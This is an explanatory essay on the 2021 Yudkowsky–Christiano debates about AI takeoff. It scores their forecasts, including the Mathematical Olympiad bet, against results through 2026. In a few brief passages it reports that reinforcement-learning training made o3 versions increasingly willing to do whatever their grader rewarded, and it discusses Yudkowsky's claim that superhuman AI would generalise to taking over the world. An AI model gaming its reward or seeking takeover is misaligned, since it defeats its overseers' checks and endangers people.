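Yudkowsky asked Christiano for the least impressive thing that could not happen before the four-year doubling. Christiano answered that he could rule out only things that would have caused such a doubling. Yudkowsky called this reply "overly valid", because it followed too directly from Christiano's premises to reveal an earlier disagreement. Christiano also named things he merely considered unlikely, such as factories that build factories in under two years, but Yudkowsky didn't expect those before the end either. Yudkowsky did say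 that if Tesla were visibly preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, chips and solar panels included, this would show that Christiano was right, but this test gave Yudkowsky no way to win.

They had the same problem with spending. Yudkowsky said that a project costing more than $50 billion would look a little like the world Christiano expected. He thought Christiano's view might make spending of $10 trillion about 20 times likelier than his own did. Christiano's estimate for the whole effort to build transformative AI was around $10 trillion, but this included chip manufacturing, data centre construction and research.

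When Yudkowsky later listed the predictions he had attributed to Christiano, this had become $10 trillion for training a single model. The list also included a four-year doubling and salaries of $10 million a year for good but ordinary programmers. Christiano accepted only the doubling as his prediction. He had never expected many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect a $10 trillion training run until after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI, so Yudkowsky had offered to concede points for two events that Christiano wasn't predicting.

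The stock market didn't offer a way to bet on the disagreement either. Christiano had invested in companies that would profit from AI, but Yudkowsky believed that Soares, who broadly shared Yudkowsky's views, had done the same.

Several other candidates failed for different reasons:

| Candidate | Who raised it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress than expected on MATH, a set of competition problems | Cotra | Yudkowsky expected most measured trends to continue, partly because developers work to improve the measures |
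| An AI that passes a Turing test against determined judges | Christiano | Neither man expected it before the decisive events |
| A major new design before GPT models really understand what is going on | Yudkowsky | They had no agreed test for "major"; by Yudkowsky's labels, Christiano counted more than one such change a year |
| Sudden kinks in progress on programming or university mathematics contests, caused by one local discovery | Shulman | Yudkowsky agreed that these would suit his view, but did not expect any particular trend to break next |

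Yudkowsky had another reason to be vague about new designs. He didn't want anyone to build AGI, so he didn't want to tell people which ideas he thought would lead to it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky wanted evidence that might appear while there was "still a year or two left on the timeline". He suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI greatly increased economic growth. He thought Christiano might count this as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because a proof in pure mathematics makes little money and has no role in Christiano's economic account.

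Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Yudkowsky said he was mostly confident that the growth would not come. He gave the proof itself about a 65% chance before the end of the world if AGI was fairly far off, and 40% if it was about five years away, because people might not get round to it. On 24 September Christiano decided that a proof would not be very surprising anyway, because an obvious approach seemed to be working and 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for it.

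The proof came in November 2026. As Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. But Christiano and Yudkowsky had never agreed whose view the proof would favour, or whether a proof found by a mathematician working with an AI would count as automated.

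### Tenfold jumps in translation

The most promising idea in September was to bet on the size of jumps. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power, and more surprised as the field grew. Yudkowsky thought this threshold sounded very easy to beat, and asked about the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models.

Christiano looked up the original paper on transformers, which reported that they needed roughly 100 times less computing power than earlier systems to translate English to German, and 10 times less for English to French. He found this surprising and counted it as evidence against his view, but did not expect such large gains to continue in crowded fields. He said it would be "a significant strike against Paul" if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory at translation the following year with a tenth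 of the computing power. Yudkowsky did expect more gains as large as the transformer's, and was pleased to have found a real difference between their views.

Yudkowsky and Christiano then tried to imagine settling the bet. In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind releases a translator in 2023 that is about as good as a person, and shows that it matched the previous best system with a twelfth of the computing power. But the comparison uses results from a year earlier, and the new system also includes another recent technique. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's translator was by then, and whether there was enough money in this kind of translation for anyone to have worked on it seriously. Both doubted they would get a clean comparison, and Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that anyone would publish the data for the most expensive models.

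On 4 November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed translation again, this time from the customer's side. Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median forecast was instant text translation about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He expected Google to lead, and both men expected the business to earn little.

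Christiano and Yudkowsky differed slightly about who would succeed. Christiano leaned towards Google and a dull combination of known methods, while Yudkowsky gave newcomers more of a chance. Christiano asked why a breakthrough from nowhere should have about a 50% chance for transformative AI but less than 10% for translation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed, and suggested arguing about the past instead.

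### Can ordinary technology be a test?

A successful bet on translation would still have left open what translation has to do with AGI. Bensinger had raised this problem in September by imagining two universes, only one of which contains an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people without needing much computing power. He saw no reason for ships or bridges to have grown more suddenly in that universe than in the other. Yudkowsky strongly agreed.

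Shulman answered that the historical record includes computer science, and that large jumps from a single new algorithm are rare there too. He already expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI was improving AI, and he thought that expecting an unprecedented new algorithm at the same moment meant assuming a "separate, additional miracle". Cotra added that the comparison with ships and bridges was about how often people find a huge improvement in something that many others are already trying to improve.

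The participants returned to the subject in the log on technology forecasting and gradualism. According to MIRI's outline, Bensinger argued there that AGI's properties are a question of computer science, and Yudkowsky argued that gradualists' reasoning would predict too little variation between people.

If Bensinger is right, Christiano could win every bet about ordinary technology and AGI could still arrive suddenly. But the same reasoning weakens Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo, because a surprise in a board game may not be much better evidence about AGI than smooth progress in other fields.

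### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found a jump in AI progress. Researchers had published EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, whereas DeepMind had trained MuZero on 200 million frames. He wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI", in the part of the field he considered closest to AGI. He added that MuZero seemed to have reached higher scores, and that he could not easily tell how many frames MuZero would have needed to match EfficientZero's.

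Shah calculated from the paper's front page that EfficientZero scored about 2.7 or 2.8 times as high as the previous best system. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores means little, and that they should ask how much more experience the older system would need to catch up. Later that day he passed on an estimate from the writer Gwern that a version of MuZero that reuses old frames would need about four times as much experience.

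MuZero plans by predicting how a game will develop, but its model had learned only from limited signals such as rewards. EfficientZero's main improvement was fairly simple. It also checks its prediction of the next state against the next frame, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at once. Barnes thought this was obvious to try and wondered why DeepMind hadn't. Christiano found that a small academic group's system, SPR, already made this kind of prediction but lacked MuZero's search through possible moves, and EfficientZero combined the two.

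On 4 November Christiano said he could believe Gwern's estimate. He guessed that MuZero was twice as efficient as the best system of the year before, which was perhaps four times as efficient as its predecessor. Gains of 4x, 2x and 4x in three successive years did not seem shocking to him. The latest gain would have surprised him more if DeepMind had earlier put a similar effort into the same task and failed, because he might then have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

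Christiano also objected to how Yudkowsky was keeping score. He argued that Yudkowsky could not gain much by pointing to single events to which Christiano would have given a 10% probability. Yudkowsky would have to give such events a higher probability himself, and accept a loss whenever nothing exciting happened.

Ngo suggested that if DeepMind believed learning from less experience was an important step towards AGI, its failure to work on this would count against Christiano's idea that people put effort into what leads to AGI. Christiano replied that learning Atari games in two hours was neither very interesting nor economically useful, and gave about a 50% chance that DeepMind felt the same.

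Yudkowsky then asked whether that argument also applied to a graph he had posted in October as possible evidence for Christiano. Most of the results on it hadn't been very profitable either, so if EfficientZero didn't count because little money was at stake, neither should most of the graph. This is a good objection, and Christiano's only answer was that most things people work hard on do improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance.

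The next day Karnofsky asked why the argument had not ended sooner. The raw numbers of frames allowed for a gain of up to 2,000 times, so he had assumed Yudkowsky meant at least a tenfold jump. Once Gwern had estimated a fourfold gain, and nobody had disputed Christiano's history of 4x, 2x and 4x gains, he expected Yudkowsky to withdraw the claim. He asked whether Yudkowsky had really meant that a fourfold gain would falsify Christiano's view.

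Yudkowsky called this "a proper confusion and probably my fault". He had at first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal rate of software improvement and didn't challenge Christiano's view.

He also said that the size of a gain was not central to his picture. He was drafting a story in which a laboratory publishes what looks like a 20% improvement, but the technique lets another project's AI learn continuously as it runs, which had not worked before. The published test result would give almost no warning of this, so even big jumps on tests like Atari would be only indirect evidence for his view.

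On 26 November Christiano claimed some credit. He listed three events:

- The gain seemed to be much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, and closer to earlier progress.
- DeepMind published similar results immediately after the discussion, so outsiders had not pulled ahead of it after all.
- DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about learning Atari from so little experience. A friend of Barnes's there said that the company had tried the method earlier, before it was focusing on this goal, and then ignored it for a while.

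Christiano said that if only one of these had happened, he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view. He therefore deserved credit when at least two did. The second and third are closely related, and he drew up the list afterwards, but before Barnes reported what her friend said, he had already suggested that DeepMind wasn't focusing on this problem.

"I broadly agree; you win a Bayes point," Yudkowsky replied. He partly blamed himself for rushing to share exciting news without allowing for how authors present their results. But he also had a model of AI under which such a jump could happen, while under Christiano's it shouldn't. He added that even if AI advanced in sudden jumps, Christiano would gain a little credit most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

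Christiano agreed that one episode should not change anyone's mind very much and belonged in a larger portfolio of predictions, but he had few others to add. When he wrote up the Olympiad bet a few months later, he said that more bets would have been better, "but I'll take what we can get".

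## What was the Mathematical Olympiad bet, and what did its outcome show?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for people under 20. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, so the score needed for a medal changes from year to year.

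Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in November 2021 about the IMO Grand Challenge, whose goal is to build an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano published their forecasts in February 2022, after OpenAI reported that it had solved some formal mathematics problems.

### The terms

Christiano's first guess was that gold was significantly more than five years away. Within a week he had looked up past problems and medal cutoffs and become less sure. His final forecast, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, was an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold between 2022 and 2025, within the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" after less research. Christiano invited him to raise the number and, when he did not, treated it as exactly 16%. They bet for credit as forecasters, not for money.

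Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He specified in advance that this would be problem 6, but that problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

This second forecast was closer to his actual view that the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard method, would be very hard for machines. Medals are a noisy measure of whether an AI can solve those problems, because in some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and an AI had four contests in which to get lucky.

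A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition used the 2015 problems to show how large the gap could be. The five easiest included two geometry problems that a computer could solve by brute force, an easy combinatorics problem, and two fairly standard problems in algebra and number theory. A program built for such problems might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6.

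Another commenter warned that a problem can be very hard for people and easy for a machine. Problem 3 of the 2005 contest was an inequality that suitable software could prove in one line. Christiano estimated a 10% chance that an inequality of this kind would be the hardest problem in one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That alone implies a 5% chance of success, more than the 4% he had forecast. He kept his forecast anyway, and said people could count it against him if an AI succeeded that way.

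### One bit against an eighth of a bit

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, doubling his relative weight. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, raising his relative weight by about 10%.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could expect to gain much from the bet. Yudkowsky's average gain, by his own probabilities, was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Christiano's average gain, by his own probabilities, was about 0.04 bits. The most likely result was that no AI would win gold and almost nobody would change their mind.

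This score depends only on the ratio of the two forecasts. If Yudkowsky had said two-thirds and Christiano one-third, a gold medal would also have earned Yudkowsky one bit. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for an event Christiano had put at 8%, and urged him to name a higher probability beforehand if so. One reader gave 30%, based on little more than intuition, and ended up 1.9 bits ahead of Christiano and 0.9 ahead of Yudkowsky.

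Another reader thought doubling anyone's weight was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and suggested an increase of about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. He pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to compare the two men's models of AI.

Christiano also wished that Yudkowsky had been the one with the unusual opinion. A commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give gold a probability even higher than 16%. This is a weakness in the bet, because a gold medal is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory of AGI if many people with no particular theory expected gold at least as strongly as he did.

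### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. They scored 28 points, which was enough for silver and one point short of gold. Even a gold score would not have met the bet's terms, because the systems took days to solve some of the problems. Christiano had said in advance that a bronze or silver would earn Yudkowsky no credit, and had guessed that there was about a 20% chance of one or the other.

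The 2025 contest took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5. In the announcement, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI said that the model worked within the human time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind then announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems, also in ordinary language and within the time limit.

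Both systems scored 35, the cutoff for gold, so either would have missed gold with one point fewer. Some readers distrusted OpenAI's result because the company had arranged its own grading. The bet didn't depend on that result, because the Olympiad's coordinators had graded Google's proofs.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the six problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team:

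| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by lengthy calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

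Problem 6 counts as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was neither geometry nor algebra. No AI solved it, so the result didn't contradict his 4% forecast.

The forecast came closer to failing in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, because problem 3 was in combinatorics and problem 6 was an algebra problem about functions. AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. Without this exception for combinatorics, his forecast would have held only because of the time limit. He had written the exception more than two years earlier because he expected combinatorics to be the hardest subject for machines, as it was in both years.

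He earned no points for this, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem. Even against a rival who had said 16%, he would have gained only log₂(0.96/0.84), or about 0.19 bits.

### Which deadline?

Yudkowsky and Christiano had forecast slightly different events. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest, so an AI finished in November 2025 could have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not his.

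Traders argued about this on the prediction site Manifold, where the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Some asked whether a new model could settle the question by taking the 2024 exam late. Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

Before that contest he set out his conditions at length, in a statement that *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) called thorough:

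- The AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in ordinary prose, but only complete solutions counted.
- It had to finish each day's three problems within four and a half hours.
- Developers had to choose the system before seeing the problems. They could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would not quibble over a single point.

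He would have given about 10% to a version that let an AI attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Success under that version would have favored Yudkowsky, who gave 16%, by log₂(0.16/0.10), or about 0.7 bits. The later deadline turned out not to matter, because the successful systems appeared within days of the contest.

The open-source condition in the Grand Challenge's original rules would have excluded the OpenAI and Google results, because neither company had released its winning model. A related market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved to "no" on 29 July. Its creator relied on tests in which models already available to the public fell well short of gold. But Yudkowsky had rejected the open-source condition from the start, and Christiano did not insist on it, so Yudkowsky did not win on a technicality.

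The main market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later reported that the market had resolved to "yes", "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky had won one bit under the agreed scoring.

### What Christiano had promised to conclude

Christiano had also written down in 2022 how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would take a gold medal as some evidence that the future is harder to predict than he had thought.

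In odds, the change on timelines is from 1:3 to 2:3, a doubling, and the change on takeoff is from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of about 2.3. One bit is a factor of two, so Christiano was prepared to move further towards Yudkowsky on takeoff than the one bit of credit he was offering him as a forecaster.

This is surprising, because in the same post he said the bet had little to do with most of their disagreements. It would not provide much evidence about the nature of intelligence, since he thought they were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It could not test whether trends continue, because there was hardly a trend to extend. It would also provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, or whether investors invest heavily in important ones, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic value.

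His reason for changing his view of takeoff was that an early gold would suggest that AI progress depends more on how much engineering effort people choose to put into a problem than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". If so, a neglected ability could improve very quickly once people worked on it.

The way AI won gold supports this only in part. OpenAI said it had not built the model specially for mathematics. It credited new methods of reinforcement learning and longer thinking time, which go beyond making the same kind of model bigger. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said a small team had done it with an idea few people believed in, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would expect. But the team worked at one of the largest AI companies, on the general language models that the whole industry was competing to improve. Google DeepMind reached the same score at the same contest, and its earlier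 systems had come within a point of gold the year before.

Christiano had also considered an outcome close to the actual result. He wrote that if an AI won gold in some years but couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would change his views in the same direction but by less.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky appears to have published an account of how much the result changed his views. The closest is Christiano's statement before the 2025 contest that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. This fits well with his 8% forecast, which implied that the event would happen only if progress reached about the 92nd percentile. A single case cannot show whether he was unlucky or had expected too narrow a range of outcomes.

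Christiano did find fault with how he had reached the number. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, as he believed experts often do (he had been at the Olympiad in 2008). Yudkowsky had also picked out the claim of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, which made it more likely to be a mistake. And wanting to stay consistent with his hasty first guess had probably kept Christiano's final number too low. All three are ordinary errors of judgement, unrelated to whether AI progress is gradual.

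### How surprising was the gold medal?

Epoch AI argued that the medal revealed little about new AI capabilities. The Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 only one was hard, and it was extremely hard. The other five were rated 25 or lower for difficulty, which had happened in only one other contest since 2000. The AI systems solved those five and failed the hard one, which was rated 50. Because no problem was rated in between, the results couldn't show where in that range their limit was.

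Earlier systems had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that a Gemini model had solved one rated 30 from the US national Olympiad. Epoch AI also found no sign of unusual insight in the new proofs. On problem 1, for instance, the systems needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence, apparently because they could not picture the shapes involved. Epoch AI was impressed, however, by the systems' reliability. Each system could submit only one solution per problem, and five of its six solutions were proofs without gaps.

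Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had foreseen most of this. In a forecast quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. Almost all of that probability came from cases where the contest had at most one hard combinatorics problem, and he said that such a win would make headlines but shouldn't change people's views much. He was wrong only about the kind of system, since the winners were general language models.

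Others were more surprised. The Manifold market had fallen from around 85% earlier in the year to about 40% just before the announcement. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled that in 2021 he had predicted AI would score 30% on the much easier MATH problems by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Epoch AI's argument is convincing about the months before July 2025, but the bet ran from February 2022. By the spring of 2025, AI could already do most of what the medal required, so winning it was a small further step. Both men had considered that much progress unlikely three years earlier, and the medal was a very large step from GPT-3. Christiano's 8% should be judged against all the progress made since he gave it.

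By that measure both forecasts were too low. Yudkowsky's 16% was closer than Christiano's 8%, but he too had expected that it would not happen. The result gives some support to his general warning that people are too sure of what AI will not do soon. It gives hardly any to his claim that AGI will arrive abruptly, because neither that claim nor Christiano's belief in gradual progress implied those probabilities for an Olympiad medal. One reader who came back to the post years later had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

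*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, published soon after the result, argues that an earlier graph pointed to a gold medal. The graph shows how long a task AI can handle, measured by the time people need for it. Commenters replied that the graph was based largely on software tasks, which may not be comparable with Olympiad problems, and that it is easy to call a result predictable after it has happened.

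### A perfect score in 2026

One contest after the bet ended, AI passed the barrier that Christiano had been most confident about. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system the same week. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and RedNote's entry went to the Olympiad's organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. An American investor gave the problems to four more AI systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all four scored 42.

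If the bet had covered one more year, the outcome to which Christiano gave a 4% chance would probably have happened too, but Yudkowsky would have gained nothing from it because he had not given a probability of his own. The best AI scores in three successive contests were 28, 35 and 42, a gain of exactly one problem each year. This looks like the steady progress Christiano expects, although the systems, the time they took and the difficulty of the problems all changed between contests, and in 2022 he had no such trend to extrapolate.

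## How have the other predictions from 2021 fared?

Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a probability for the Olympiad bet, but few other forecasts in the logs can be scored so easily. Within a few minutes, a speaker may stake his whole view on one claim, mention a suspicion about another, and invent a science-fiction story on request. This table shows how firmly each speaker made his prediction, with the looser guesses and suspicions in the last three rows.

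| Prediction | Speaker | How firmly he put it | By December 2026 | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The research that leads to transformative AI will be crowded and well funded | Christiano | Staked his view on it | The leading models come from a crowded, very expensive race | No, but right so far |
| Nvidia will lose ground to other AI companies, and its markup will shrink | Christiano | "I do predict" it | Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion | Yes, wrong |
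| A given government will prepare for AGI no better than for the 2007 mortgage crisis | Yudkowsky | Over 50% | New institutes and summits; the main US bills are not law | No |
| AI will be superhuman at mathematics, programming and much science well before AGI | Ngo | A general expectation | AI has solved famous open problems | Largely right on mathematics, but the systems are not narrow |
| AI will speed up AI research for years before it can take over | Christiano | A central expectation | AI writes most of the leading labs' code | Partly |
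| World growth will stay on trend until the end | Yudkowsky | His "mainline view" | Growth is still about 3% a year | No, but right so far |
| Less than five years will separate roughly human AGI from AI that can end the world | Yudkowsky | "Mostly expect" | Nobody agrees when the five years begin | No |
| Income from AI coding tools will start below $10 million a year, then double annually | Christiano | "Maybe something like" this | AI companies' income has grown far faster | Almost certainly too low |
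| Bigger versions of GPT-3 alone will not be the first path to AGI | Yudkowsky | A "current suspicion" | Developers have added other kinds of training | Probably right |
| The AI that kills people will have a dial that makes it more dangerous | Yudkowsky | "Likely" | Models improve with more thinking time | The dial exists; the rest is open |

Barnett saw no clear winner in 2025. Events in 2026 make several of the forecasts easier to judge, although some outcomes fit both men's views.

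### A bigger GPT-3, or an AI with a dial

In their first log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether bigger versions of GPT-3 would become AGI. Yudkowsky called this approach "Stack More Layers", and suspected that it would not by itself lead to a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI". One reason was that MuZero's operators could make it search further ahead by giving it more computing power, while GPT-3 had no such setting. He expected the AI that kills people to have one, and told Ngo that turning it up would mean letting the program's loops run longer on more chips.

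OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 in 2026, but by then developers had stopped relying on size alone. They also train language models by reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before answering. OpenAI credited both methods for its Olympiad gold in 2025. These models can usually solve harder problems when given longer to think, an option GPT-3 lacked.

Operators can also run more copies. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for one agent.

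Yudkowsky's suspicion has therefore held up well, but his deeper claim is harder to score. On 21 September 2021, he told Christiano that it would count in the claim's favour if GPT-style systems stopped improving until somebody found a new design. He would take this as a sign that human brains differ from chimpanzees' in more than size. Christiano objected that GPT-3 already contained small design changes. Yudkowsky said he would not count changes that small, but would count something like the transformer. Reinforcement learning is a new way to train much the same kind of network, and neither man had said how to count that.

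In the second log, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed Yudkowsky's 2008 emphasis on AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky said he had overlooked a "more boring way" for AI to advance, which was to put 10,000 specialized chips on a problem. He added that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in similar ways. Much of the progress since 2021 has again come from more computing power.

The same history should worry Ngo. He was reassured that GPT-3 could reason a little without first learning to act in complicated environments, and said he would have been "significantly less optimistic" if language models had needed such training to reason. Models learned some reasoning from text and then improved a great deal through reinforcement learning, so the outcome falls between the two cases. Højmark and colleagues found that this kind of training made versions of o3 increasingly willing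 to do whatever their grader rewarded.

### Strong mathematics from general agents

Ngo expected AI to surpass people at mathematics long before it could do everything they can. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

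A month earlier, OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof, which a computer has checked. The proof shows that a fluid obeying the equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Live Science also reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

These results do not contradict Yudkowsky, who thought a safe theorem prover might be possible and did not mind if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. But they came from general language models, which developers also use to write software and carry out tasks on computers, and neither he nor Ngo described that kind of AI. Yudkowsky had imagined a shallow memorizer of proof patterns, and Ngo a narrow system more like a chess program.

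Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim in his first session with Ngo, that the obvious successors of the AI of the time were "extremely liable" to generalize to taking over the world if they became sufficiently superhuman at some task. He expected this to happen more slowly if the task was proving theorems. General agents can now solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, and they have not taken over. This is some evidence against his claim, but he never said how superhuman they would have to be.

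Ngo hasn't clearly been proved right either. He had hoped for AI that was brilliant at mathematics and had no goals in the outside world. Claude Mythos 5 and other Claude models attacked real computer systems during a security exercise, so strong general models can clearly pursue a goal through a series of actions. This doesn't establish Yudkowsky's claim that such skills come together, as skill at driving red cars comes with skill at driving blue ones, because developers deliberately trained the same models to do both mathematics and computer work. Nobody has tested whether a model equally good at mathematics, but not trained to act, would have learned to act anyway.

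There is less evidence from other sciences. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) quoted a researcher who called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. The agents were studying data that others had collected, a task Yudkowsky considered less dangerous than planning experiments.

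Yudkowsky had given Ngo a much harder test on 14 September. He did not think the world would last until AI could build a system that makes two strawberries, identical down to their cells, and puts them on a plate. That would require an AI to invent a new branch of engineering in which it couldn't run many detailed simulations with little compute. Ngo thought this was a reasonable test, and none of these results comes close to meeting it.

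### How long can an agent keep going?

Ngo's AI scientist that forgets what it is doing after a week or a month was a thought experiment rather than a forecast, but it described a real weakness of early language models. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (March 2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tracked how quickly that weakness was fading. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimated how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and was around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025.

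As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Going from 50 minutes to an eight-hour day requires a little over three doublings, which would take about 23 months at the earlier rate, so progress has been at least as fast as that rate.

This measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the AI runs, so an AI that does a day's work in an hour may never face Ngo's problem. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on Navier–Stokes are not conclusive either, because agents in a team can pass work to one another. Ngo's example also assumed that developers would not train AI to stay on task for long, but companies had strong reasons to train it that way.

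### The human range

In their debate about "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how quickly AI would go from much worse than people to much better. Christiano thought it would "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through that range faster with each new skill, as it had with Go compared with chess.

Several recent tests favour Yudkowsky. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored less than 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a revised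 version in September 2026, according to QbitAI (September 2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Part of this speed comes from how people make the tests. They choose problems that current AI can't do, so scores start near zero, and a test may cover only a small part of the range from an ordinary person to an expert. Christiano had also told Yudkowsky that he expected AI to go from a weak human level to the best in years rather than decades, so a rise that takes a year or two fits part of what he said, though it is hard to call slow.

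### The gold rush

Christiano was most willing to be proved wrong about the role of money and crowding in AI progress. On 4 November 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed what would count against his view. Christiano ranked several areas of AI by how crowded they were, from learning Atari games quickly, which was neglected, to language and image recognition, which were busier. He said that anything close to transformative AI would be far more crowded than the busiest of these, and that a big application arising from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

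Yudkowsky thought the decisive prototype could easily come from outside the main area of investment. He compared it to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which cost almost nothing relative to world spending on other ways to travel. He could also imagine AGI coming from the most heavily funded work, but thought this sounded less like the history he knew.

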